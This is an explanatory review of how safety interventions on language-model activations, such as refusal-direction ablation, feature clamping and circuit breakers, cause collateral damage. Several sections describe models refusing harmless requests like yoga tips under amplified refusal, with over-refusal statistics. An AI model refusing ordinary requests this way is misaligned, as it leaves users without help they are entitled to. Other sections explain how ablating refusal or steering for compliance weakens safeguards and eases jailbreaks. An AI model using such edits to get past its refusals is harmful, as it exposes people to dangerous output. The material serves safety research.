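# Collateral Damage from Suppressing Internal Features in Language Models

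## How a safety method suppresses a feature inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Developers train chat models to decline dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around that training. Some safety methods therefore act on the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, rather than on the wording of the prompt. If harmful behaviour depends on an identifiable pattern in those numbers, then deleting or scrambling the pattern should block the behaviour however the request is worded. But the model uses the same numbers for everything else it does, so an intervention against weapon-making instructions can also make it worse at arithmetic or unwilling to discuss yoga.

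### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A model first splits its input into tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word, and turns every token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from one token's list to another's, and a feed-forward part, which processes each list separately. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes a correction and adds it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

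$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathcal{F}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the list after layer $\ell$ and $\mathcal{F}_{\ell}$ is whatever that layer computes. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers communicate by reading from it and adding to it. The list of numbers at one layer for one token is an activation. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. An edit at an early layer can therefore reach every layer after it, including those unrelated to the target behaviour.

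An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in that space. For example, the further an activation lies along the direction for French, the more strongly the model represents the text as French. A feature is a property of the input or planned output that the model represents internally, often as one of these directions.

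In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) show how to find the direction that represents a feature. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction pointing from "harmless" to "harmful". They computed it at many layers and token positions and kept the candidate that best controlled refusal. In 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, adding this direction alone to the activations made the model refuse harmless instructions.

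The "refusal direction" is named for its effect when added to a model's activations. Arditi and colleagues concede that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead, or something without a simple name, so changing it may affect more than refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a geometrically distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

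### Three interventions

The simplest intervention edits activations along one direction while the model runs. Adding a multiple of the direction strengthens the concept it represents, and subtracting one weakens it. Directional ablation removes the activation's whole component along the direction and leaves the rest unchanged. The operator must choose a layer and, when adding or subtracting, a strength. For *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark for the side effects of such edits, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tried layers from a quarter to four-fifths of the way through the model and whole-number strengths from −3 to 3, then kept the settings that worked best on held-out prompts.

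Clamping fixes a feature's value at a chosen number, whatever the input, and passes the altered activation on to the next layer. It works on finer-grained features, which come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft. The SAE's dictionary had 24,576 features, of which 32 were active at a time. To find the features behind refusal, they recorded which ones were active while the model declined to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. That left fewer than 100 candidates, and they clamped number 22373, which had the strongest and most consistent effect.

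Representation rerouting, the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), changes the model itself by training it on two collections of text. The first contains harmful answers, and training changes the model's activations on them until they no longer resemble the original ones. The second, called the retain set, contains ordinary conversations and other examples that the defence should leave alone, and training keeps the activations on these as they were. When the trained model starts a harmful answer, its activations are no longer useful for continuing it, and the answer breaks down. Zou and colleagues use the term "circuit breaker" for any defence that interrupts harmful output by acting on the model's internal activations.

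Direction editing and clamping, as described here, act at run time and leave the model's weights unchanged, so an operator can adjust the strength for each request or switch the edit off. Rerouting is trained into the model, so nobody has to intervene afterwards, though its effect still appears only at run time. Zou and colleagues gave a rerouted Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the opening words of a harmful set of instructions as though the model had already begun to answer. From layer 10 on, its activations moved sharply away from those of the original model before it had generated any words.

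### Suppressing harm and amplifying refusal

An operator can use these tools against harmful output in two ways. One is to suppress the harmful feature, as rerouting does, so that the model lacks what it needs to build the answer. The other is to amplify a protective feature, usually refusal, so that the model declines before it starts to answer. The clamp on feature 22373 works this way.

Amplifying the refusal feature also makes the model refuse safe prompts, because the clamp holds the feature high on every input, safe or unsafe. O'Brien and colleagues tested the clamp on WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that includes many in the style of jailbreaks. With the clamp at 12, refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 58% to 96%, and refusals of safe prompts rose from 6% to 68%. Lowering the clamp to 10 gave refusal rates of 91% for unsafe prompts and 41% for safe ones. Siu and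 colleagues did not benchmark adding a refusal direction, because earlier work had shown that it leads to blanket refusal.

Suppression ought to be gentler, since it should change little where the harmful feature is absent, but it has trouble with borderline questions. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined activations in models trained with rerouting and three other kinds of defensive training. The activations for harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as what meth does to the human body, were partly mixed with those for harmful questions, and the models tended to treat both kinds of question the same way.

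Confusingly, "refusal steering" in this literature often means deleting refusal, which is an attack. Siu and colleagues' refusal experiments do this. They are good evidence of how refusal connects to other behaviour, but they do not measure the side effects of a defence.

### Four kinds of collateral damage

The most obvious side effect is lower accuracy on ordinary tasks. Clamping the refusal feature at 12 lowered Phi-3 Mini's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.5% to 35.6%. The model attempted the problems and got them wrong; O'Brien and colleagues checked for refusals of benchmark questions and found none.

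Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. Arditi and colleagues asked Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, for three physical health benefits of yoga, and it gave them. When they added the refusal direction, the model refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

An edit can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to its target. Siu and colleagues steered models against hallucination (making unsupported or contradictory statements), then measured how often the models agreed with left-leaning political opinions. The shifts ranged from 25 points rightward to 28 points leftward. When they targeted contradictions of the supplied text, the direction differed between models, with Gemma-2-2B moving left and Llama-3.1-8B moving right.

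The most awkward side effect for a safety method is that it can weaken other safeguards. The same steering against contradictions left Llama-3.1-8B partially jailbroken, more willing to agree with toxic statements about demographic groups, and worse at simple moral judgements. This happened with conditional steering, a more careful variant that applies the edit only to prompts whose activations resemble a reference pattern.

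Other work suggests that this effect is not limited to one benchmark. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering for a range of behaviours changed how often models complied with harmful requests, typically by less than 15 percentage points on plain requests but often by more than 30 under simple jailbreak templates. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), even steering a model to write its output in the JSON data format made an automated jailbreak more successful. The final success rate was only 14% on 50 test questions, so this result is suggestive at best.

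### The yardsticks

Researchers usually measure accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They compare a model's scores before and after an intervention, and the change matters more than the absolute score. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25% on average. Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score fell from 68.8% to 36.0% under the clamp, losing about three-quarters of its margin over guessing.

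The standard measure of protection is attack success rate, the share of adversarial harmful requests that a model complies with. A model that refuses everything would score zero. Lu and colleagues found that one defence substantially cut attack success on Qwen2.5-7B, but the defended model refused more than half of the harmless prompts in each of four test sets. Attack success rate therefore means little without the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

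The attack success rate and the over-refusal rate also need different scoring tools. A classifier that looks for harmful content can judge whether an attack succeeded. But *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that it misses over-refusals, because the refusal of a harmless question contains nothing harmful. To detect these, researchers usually search the answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or ask another language model to judge.

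Four sets of harmless requests that look harmful recur in this literature. The oldest, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), has 250 safe prompts of ten types, all written by hand. Some use a word with a double meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), while others describe a safe target, such as a fish to be gutted, or a safe setting, such as a video game. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts to catch models that comply with anything. XSTest has become less useful because Llama-3-70B could already answer nearly all the safe prompts by 2024. Zou and colleagues also put XSTest into the retain set for their circuit breakers, so a good XSTest score for those models partly reflects training on the test.

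OKTest follows a similar idea with less manual work. In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) compiled over a thousand sensitive words, had GPT-4 write safe questions containing them, and checked the results by hand, which gave 300 test questions. PHTest is larger, with 3,260 prompts according to *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024). In *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*, An, Zhu and colleagues (2024) generated these prompts automatically, with "how to kill a mosquito" as the typical example, and labelled controversial ones separately.

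OR-Bench is the largest of these benchmarks, with 80,000 prompts. To build it, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a lightly safeguarded model write toxic requests and then rewrite each one into five similar but harmless prompts. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. A hard subset of about 1,000 keeps only safe prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and a further 600 toxic prompts serve as the equivalent of XSTest's unsafe counterparts. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing the toxic prompts and refusing the hard safe ones was 0.89. For most models, then, greater safety came with more over-refusal even before anyone edited their activations.

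All four sets deliberately focus on borderline prompts, so a high refusal rate on them does not mean that everyday users are refused as often. To study everyday use, researchers use WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. *WildChat* (2024) describes how users received free access in exchange for consenting to have their chats recorded. Some of the conversations are labeled adversarial or explicit, as *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) notes, but most requests are nowhere near the borderline. Cui and colleagues observe that randomly sampled natural prompts produce very few refusals.

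How much a defence appears to harm a model can depend on the test. On WildChat, Zou and colleagues found that rerouting raised refusals from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral-7B. Lu and colleagues retrained the same kind of circuit breaker on Llama-3-8B to resist attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The model's MMLU score fell only from 68.3% to 67.7%, and its GSM8K score also barely changed, but refusals rose from 8% to 36% on OR-Bench and from 14% to 52% on PHTest. Some of the gap between the two studies must come from their different training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the test. But the second study used the same model for all four tests, and someone who looked only at MMLU and GSM8K would have concluded that the defence did almost no harm.

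## Removing or adding a direction

A simple calculation can estimate some of the side effects of editing activations along a single direction. It suggests that a careful edit should do very little harm to ordinary abilities, and accuracy tests mostly support this. Safety tests show more damage, especially when someone deliberately attacks the edited model.

### Finding the direction

Operators usually find a direction as Arditi and colleagues did, by subtracting one average activation from another. Write $\mu_+$ for the average on the harmful prompts, at one layer and one token position, and $\mu_-$ for the average on the harmless ones. Scaled to length 1, the direction is

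$$r = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}$$

Averaging cancels most of the variation among prompts within a set but keeps every systematic difference between the sets, including unintended ones. If the harmful prompts were also shorter, $r$ would partly be a direction for short prompts.

*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, a paper on reducing over-refusal, ranks candidate directions from different layers and token positions by how much removing each one lowers a refusal score. The score is the log of the total probability that the model gives to refusal openers such as "Sorry" as the first token of its answer, minus the log of the total probability it gives to all other tokens. The paper also discards any candidate whose removal shifts the first-token probabilities by more than 0.2 in KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This filter guards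 against collateral damage, and the paper credits it with preserving general accuracy. However, it checks only the first token, so it could miss damage that appears later in the answer.

### Ablation and the cosine rule

For an activation $h$, the formula for directional ablation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

The dot product $h \cdot r$ measures how far $h$ extends along $r$, and the edit makes it zero for every prompt. To remove refusal, operators usually apply the formula at every layer and every token position. They can also build it into the model's weights in advance, so the edited model takes no more time or memory to run than the original.

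Now suppose that the model also has a benign feature, say the subject of kitchen knives, with its own unit direction $f$. If $f$ were perpendicular to $r$, ablation would not touch it. Let the cosine between them be 0.3 instead, which is a modest overlap. A harmless question about knives produces the activation $h = 5f$, so a later layer that looks for the feature reads off $h \cdot f = 5$. This activation extends $5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$ units along $r$, and ablation removes all 1.5. The removed piece in turn overlaps $f$ by 0.3, so the readout becomes

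$$h' \cdot f = 5 - 1.5 \times 0.3 = 4.55$$

The benign feature has lost 9% of its strength, which is the square of the cosine. Because of the squaring, the loss is small for distant features and rises steeply for closer ones. A cosine of 0.1 means a 1% loss, 0.6 means 36%, and 0.9 means 81%. The damage should therefore fall mainly on harmless subjects that the model represents similarly to harmful ones.

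The rule covers one feature at one layer. Later layers process the altered activation non-linearly, so a 9% loss might disappear or might change the model's output. Measured accuracy losses are small, at least after the screening described above. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* ablated a false-refusal direction (defined below) from five chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and MMLU accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in each.

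A written instruction can lower a model's benchmark score more than ablation does. In the same paper, putting Llama 2's default safety instructions in front of each prompt lowered Llama-3-8B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, from 53.9% to 45.9%, while ablation lowered it only to 52.8%.

### Addition shifts every token

Adding a direction follows an even simpler formula:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

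Here $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength, which is negative for subtraction. The size of the change does not depend on $h$, and this causes most of the problems with addition. In the knife question, subtracting 4 units of $r$ lowers the benign readout by $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$, from 5 to 3.8, a loss of 24% compared with 9% for ablation. On a prompt with nothing along either direction, ablation changes nothing, but subtraction pushes the benign readout from 0 to −1.2. The two edits are the same only when the activation has exactly 4 units along $r$. At every other token, including those of a recipe or a proof, subtraction removes too much or too little. Conditional steering is an attempt to avoid this.

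*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* makes a direct comparison on Llama-2-7B by adding the refusal direction on top of the ablation to get a helpful model with stronger protection. The addition made the model safer, but it also lowered accuracy on MMLU and ARC-C and made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. The score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 45.3 to 64.6 at one of the stronger settings. It rose because the model had become more conservative and more inclined to decline, which TruthfulQA scores favorably, so this side effect would look like an improvement on that benchmark alone.

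The paper also compares its ablation with SCAN, an earlier method that uses a classifier to decide when to steer refusal up or down. Llama-2-7B scored 47.6% on MMLU unedited, 47.2% after ablation and 40.5% with SCAN. But the model answered more of XSTest's safe prompts with SCAN (91.8%) than after ablation (85.2%). SCAN's own authors reported its figures and may have used different test conditions.

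### The affine variant

Ablation sets the component along $r$ to zero, which may be an unusual value for the model. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out that typical activations often lie far from the origin, so an activation with no component along $r$ may not correspond to a prompt without the concept.

Suppose, for example, that harmless prompts average 6 units along the refusal direction and harmful ones average 10. Ablation sets both averages to 0. This moves the harmless prompts by an average of 6 units, more than the 4 units that separated the two groups. A benign feature with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the refusal direction loses 1.8 units on the average harmless prompt.

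The affine variant puts back the harmless average after removing the component:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r + (\mu_- \cdot r)\,r$$

An average harmless prompt now stays at 6, and an average harmful one moves from 10 to 6. Marshall and colleagues add a further term, $\alpha(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, to make the edit adjustable. At $\alpha = 0$ the activation has the component typical of harmless prompts, and at $\alpha = 1$ it has the component typical of harmful ones.

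Marshall and colleagues tried the method on ten open models. The most striking result came from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer and carries a running summary of the text from token to token. Plain ablation reduced its output to stray numbers and word fragments, while the affine edit kept it coherent. After inspecting the activations, they concluded that ablation was far too strong an intervention in this network, though not in Llama 2. The correction may therefore matter little in many transformers, and the evidence that it can keep output coherent when ablation does not comes mainly from this one model.

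The affine edit also gives tighter control than addition, because a given setting produces nearly the same behaviour on every prompt. But this does not make it more selective. With the setting at 1, Llama-3-8B refused a harmless request to list things to keep in mind when changing careers. Marshall and colleagues made their edits near the middle of each model, and found that editing a badly chosen layer either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense.

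### Separating false refusal from true refusal

An operator who wants to fix over-refusal could look for a direction specific to it. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* does this by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for pseudo-harmful ones, such as "how do I kill a Python process?". The result is the false-refusal direction, $w$. The paper calls the direction from genuinely harmful prompts true refusal, which corresponds to $r$.

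Ablating $w$ on its own does not work because it also makes the model comply with many more harmful prompts. Llama-2-7B originally complied with 2.3% of harmful prompts and 14.8% of the prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset. Without $w$, it complied with 46.1% of the harmful prompts and all of the OR-Bench prompts. The cosine rule shows how this can happen. If the two directions had a cosine of 0.8, removing one would remove 64% of a pure signal along the other.

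The remedy is to subtract from $w$ the part that it shares with $r$ before using it:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,(w \cdot r)\,r$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the new direction $w'$ is perpendicular to $r$, so ablating it leaves the true-refusal component of the activation unchanged, at least at the layer both directions come from. After this ablation, Llama-2-7B's compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 3.1%, while its compliance on OR-Bench rose to 65.6%.

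Full orthogonalization ($\lambda = 1$) can still leave a model too cautious, because a harmless question may share features with harmful ones. When asked how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking, Llama-2-7B refused at $\lambda = 1$. At 0.8 it discussed the question but advised against the practice, and at 0.6 it gave step-by-step instructions. With $\lambda$ below 1, the orthogonalization is partial, so some of the shared part stays in $w'$ and ablating $w'$ removes it.

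How far $\lambda$ can safely be lowered depends on the model. In Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, lowering it soon increased compliance with harmful prompts, so the paper recommends keeping it between 0.8 and 1. It could be set lower in Llama-2-13B, which suggests that this model's two kinds of refusal were further apart to begin with.

The safety test for these results used two sets of plainly harmful, undisguised requests. A model might pass such a test and still have become easier to jailbreak.

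### Three kinds of specificity

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tests specificity, the degree to which an intervention changes only its target, and splits it into three parts. General specificity means that the intervention preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviour; an edit that reduces over-refusal, for example, should not stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Robust specificity means that it also preserves the related behaviour under unfamiliar or adversarial conditions. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. Most covered general abilities at best, two covered control specificity, and none covered robust specificity.

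The main experiment tried to reduce over-refusal in four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B. It compared five methods, four of which add a vector to the activations:

- Difference in means takes the vector between two group averages, as described above.
- A linear probe trains a classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart and uses the classifier's weights as the vector.
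- A supervised steering vector (SSV) comes from training the vector itself, adjusting it until the model produces the desired answers.
- ReFT-r1 combines the probe's objective with the SSV's and adds a penalty that keeps the edit sparse.
- Partial orthogonalization, the only one of the five that ablates, works as in the previous section.

Each edit touched a single layer and token position, which should keep disruption low. For the four additive methods, Goyal and Daumé also included harmful requests paired with refusals in the training examples, so that the vector would not weaken refusal of truly harmful requests. They then chose the strength and position that gave the widest gap between compliance with pseudo-harmful prompts and compliance with harmful ones, without considering jailbreaks.

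The edits preserved general abilities fairly well, with one exception. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and method, MMLU scores changed by between −0.08 and +0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Goyal and Daumé found none of these losses statistically significant. But with 500 questions per test, they could easily have missed a real loss of 0.02 or 0.03.

The exception was SSV on Qwen-7B. MMLU fell from 0.62 to 0.33, not far above guessing, and GSM8K fell from 0.19 to 0.02. Perplexity, which is higher for less fluent text, rose from about 4 to 16. Compliance on OR-Bench fell by 0.02, so the model did not become more helpful either. The harmful examples included in training as a safeguard seem to have contributed to these results. When Goyal and Daumé trained the same kind of vector on the same model without them, MMLU fell by only 0.03 and compliance on OR-Bench rose by 0.36.

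The safety score on direct harmful requests also changed little, by between −0.10 and +0.05 across the 20 combinations. This score is 1 minus the harmfulness that Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, assigned to the answers. The clearest losses were 0.10 for the linear probe on Llama-8B and 0.07 to 0.08 for three methods on Llama-3B.

To test robustness, Goyal and Daumé put known jailbreak texts in front of the harmful requests, pairing 25 texts with 100 requests to get 2,500 prompts. Safety scores fell in all 20 combinations. The drops were largest on Llama-8B, where the score was 0.55 before steering and fell by 0.19 to 0.30, or 35% to 55%. Scores fell by 0.05 to 0.18 on Qwen-7B, 0.08 to 0.15 on Llama-3B and 0.10 to 0.16 on Gemma-2B.

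The table gives the results for Llama-8B. The top row shows the unedited model's scores and the other rows show changes from them.

| Method | Compliance on OR-Bench (hard) | MMLU | Safety, direct requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference in means | +0.15 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Linear probe | +0.32 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
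| SSV | −0.21 | −0.08 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Partial orthogonalization | +0.57 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

The table only loosely supports Goyal and Daumé's reading of their results as a tension between usefulness and robustness, in which the methods that reduce over-refusal most also tend to weaken the model most. Partial orthogonalization raised compliance on OR-Bench by far the most, to 100%, yet reduced jailbreak resistance less than difference in means or the linear probe did. Under SSV, the model refused more OR-Bench prompts but was still easier to jailbreak, so greater compliance does not fully explain the loss of jailbreak resistance.

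Including harmful examples in training as a safeguard helped little. Under jailbreaks, the four additive methods lowered Llama-8B's safety score by 0.27 to 0.32 without those examples and by 0.19 to 0.30 with them. For difference in means, the drop was 0.28 in both cases.

A plot by Goyal and Daumé suggests why an edit can raise compliance with disguised harmful requests but not with direct ones. They plotted activations from layer 20 of Qwen-7B in two dimensions. Harmful requests on their own were separate from harmless ones, but putting a jailbreak text in front moved them markedly towards the harmless region. A vector trained to raise compliance for activations in that region will therefore raise it for these requests too. The plot keeps only the two directions of greatest variation and may hide some separation, but Goyal and Daumé saw the same pattern in the other models.

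The paper strengthens its case considerably by repeating the experiment on a problem unrelated to refusal. Models sometimes ignore a supplied document when it contradicts what they learned in training. Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on the document, checked that the models could still answer from memory without one, and then supplied a distracting document. For instance, they paired a question about the 1994 college basketball champions with a sentence about who won in 1996.

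Reliance on relevant documents rose in every case, by 0.08 to 0.27, and the models mostly answered from memory as well as before. With a distracting document, accuracy always fell, from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25 on Llama-8B and from 0.25 to between 0.01 and 0.08 on Qwen-7B. Steering had made the models rely on whatever text they received, relevant or not. SSV also failed badly again, this time on Llama-8B, where it lowered the MMLU score by 0.27, while on Qwen-7B it now did little harm. It seems hard to predict which combination of method and model will fail.

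All four models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of these losses may not carry over to much larger systems.

### Steering for convenience

Over-refusal is at least related to true refusal, but *Steering Externalities* examines edits that a developer might make without thinking about safety. It uses two vectors, both derived without harmful text. The first makes the model more compliant. To derive it, the paper pairs each of 100 ordinary instructions with a short refusal and a short helpful opening, then finds the main direction that separates the two. The second makes the model answer in JSON, and comes from the average difference between prompts with and without a request for that format.

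The benefits were modest. Compliance steering reduced refusals of 100 harmless prompts from 9% to 6% on Llama-2-7B, from 2% to 0% on Llama-3-8B and from 18% to 1% on Gemma-7B. JSON steering raised the share of valid outputs by 6 to 13 percentage points.

Steering made the models answer more of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Compliance steering raised the share that Llama-3-8B answered from 2% to 38.5%, without any jailbreak. This harm outweighed the possible benefit, since the model had refused only 2% of harmless prompts before steering. JSON steering raised Llama-2-7B's share from 0% to 11.5%. An automated jailbreak against Llama-2-7B succeeded on 77% of the requests without steering, 95% with compliance steering and about 89% with JSON steering. These results use all 400 requests, so they are much firmer evidence than the paper's trial with 50.

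The JSON edit measures how far each activation already extends along the JSON direction and adds just enough to reach the average for prompts that ask for JSON. It is an affine edit, which sets one component to a value that the model produces naturally, but it still weakened refusals. Choosing a sensible target value prevents the kind of collapse that Marshall and colleagues saw, but it does not protect other features that overlap with the direction.

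*Steering Externalities* offers an explanation that uses the same geometry as the knife example. Suppose that the model refuses when a harmfulness score $s = g \cdot h$ exceeds some threshold, where $g$ is a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes the score to

$$g \cdot (h + \alpha v) = s + \alpha\,(g \cdot v)$$

If $v$ points even slightly away from harmfulness, every prompt's score falls by the same amount. With a refusal threshold of 3, a strength of 5 and a cosine of −0.3, each score falls by 1.5. A request that scored 4 now scores 2.5, so the model answers it. A blatantly harmful request that scored 9 now scores 7.5, and the model still refuses it. This would explain why a vector can look safe on obvious cases but fail on those near the threshold, where jailbreaks are designed to fall.

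Two measurements fit the account. First, a linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless prompts at every layer of the unsteered model, so a direction like $g$ exists. Second, many harmful prompts had moved towards the harmless region after steering. In a two-dimensional plot of layer 30, 60.8% of harmful prompts fell on the harmless side of the dividing line under compliance steering, and 58.2% under JSON steering.

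These percentages may be misleading because the paper drew the dividing line in a t-SNE plot rather than in the full activation space. t-SNE keeps similar points together but distorts the distances between groups. The two vectors also moved almost equal shares of prompts, although compliance steering weakened refusals more. The direction of the movement is believable, but its size is a poor guide to how many harmful requests the model will answer.

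The damage also seems to happen early in the answer. The paper compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models along a set of harmful answers. The difference was largest over the first few tokens and soon settled at a lower level. Those tokens are where a chat model normally starts to refuse or comply, with "Sorry" or "Sure", and once it has begun to comply it tends to continue. If the answer has to start with an opening brace, as a JSON object does, the model can't start with "Sorry".

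### Steering against social bias

In work on stereotypes, which uses the same edits, a related problem is that a good overall score can hide what the edit did. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, compared steering on pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones, and aggregate metrics hid this difference.

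Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes the activation space less even, so that unrelated behaviours end up with similar directions. By the cosine rule, that would make any edit less precise. This is still a hypothesis, but it matters for safety work because nearly all the models people use are fine-tuned.

StereoSet, a common benchmark for stereotypes, shows how a summary score can hide damage. Each item has a context and three possible continuations: one stereotypical, one that goes against the stereotype and one that is irrelevant. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", the irrelevant option is "Dogs have funny tails". The benchmark's coherence score $L$ is the percentage of items on which the model gives at least one of the relevant options a higher probability than the irrelevant one. Its stereotype score $S$ is the percentage on which the model prefers the stereotype to its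 opposite, so 50 is ideal. A combined score multiplies them:

$$\text{ICAT} = L \times \frac{\min(S,\ 100 - S)}{50}$$

A model with $L = 90$ and $S = 60$ has a combined score of 72. If an edit brings $S$ to the ideal value of 50 but lowers $L$ to 80, the combined score rises to 80, even though the model fails twice as often to prefer a relevant sentence to an irrelevant one.

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, used StereoSet to test how removing one bias affects the others. Two of their four methods were directional ablation. For gender, they took the difference between the model's activations for pairs such as "He is" and "She is", extracted the main direction from those differences, and projected it out of either one late layer or the last five. The other two methods were a written instruction and an edit to the model's weights.

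Across ten models, the targeted bias sometimes fell, but biases in other categories often grew and coherence often dropped. Siu and colleagues, who mostly studied other behaviours, also found substantial entanglement with every steering method they tried. Chand and colleagues' overall finding pools all four methods, so it does not show that ablation in particular caused the damage. Their results for religion come from only 78 items, too few to measure a small shift.

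*Shifting Perspectives* (2025) reports more favorable results for steering. Steering vectors did better than prompting and Self-Debias, an earlier technique, on three bias benchmarks, including StereoSet, and on MMLU. This need not contradict Chand and colleagues, because steering can be the best available way to reduce a chosen bias and still make a different one worse, which an average over categories would not reveal.

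## Clamping sparse autoencoder features

When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a single refusal feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), accuracy fell much further than it does under directional ablation. Clamping ought to do less collateral damage, because an operator can change one SAE feature and leave the others alone, while a direction computed from averages mixes together everything that separates two sets of prompts. Some later SAE-based defences do less damage, but they don't eliminate it.

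### Encoder, decoder and reconstruction error

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of feature values $z$. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the activation, $\hat{h}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ so that the SAE reproduces activations more closely with few features. The function $\sigma$ sets most values to zero. In O'Brien and colleagues' SAE, it keeps the 32 largest values for each token, while in the public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, it removes every value below a learned threshold.

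Each feature $i$ has its own column $d_i$ in the decoder matrix, known as its decoder direction. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of these directions:

$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The reconstruction $\hat{h}$ never matches $h$ exactly, and the difference $e = h - \hat{h}$ is the reconstruction error. Passing on $\hat{h}$ alone would lose $e$ at every token, even if no feature were edited. O'Brien and colleagues found that the effect on Phi-3 Mini was small, with MMLU falling from 68.8% to 66.5% and GSM8K rising from 82.5% to 85.7%. Their steering experiments add $e$ back after the edit, so an unedited activation passes through unchanged. However, clamping cannot remove any part of a harmful concept that the SAE fails to capture, because that part stays in $e$.

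### Clamping down and clamping up

Clamping a feature from its value $z$ to a chosen number $c$ changes only one term of the sum. Once the error is back in place, the new activation is

$$h' = h + (c - z)\,d$$

where $d$ is the feature's decoder direction. If $d$ has length 1, clamping an inactive feature to 12 moves the activation 12 units along $d$.

Suppose a feature has the value 5 at one token and 0 at the next. Clamping it to 0 subtracts $5d$ from the first activation and leaves the second unchanged. Clamping it to 12 adds $7d$ to the first and $12d$ to the second, so the largest changes fall on tokens where the feature was inactive. With 32 of 24,576 features active at a time, the average feature is active at only about one token in 770. At nearly every token, clamping to 12 would therefore add 3.6 units to a benign feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with $d$.

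Clamping to zero should therefore do less harm than directional ablation, which alters activations even where the feature is inactive. One use of downward clamping is to remove knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper by Farrell, Lau and Conmy, as evidence that feature steering can make a model unlearn biology.

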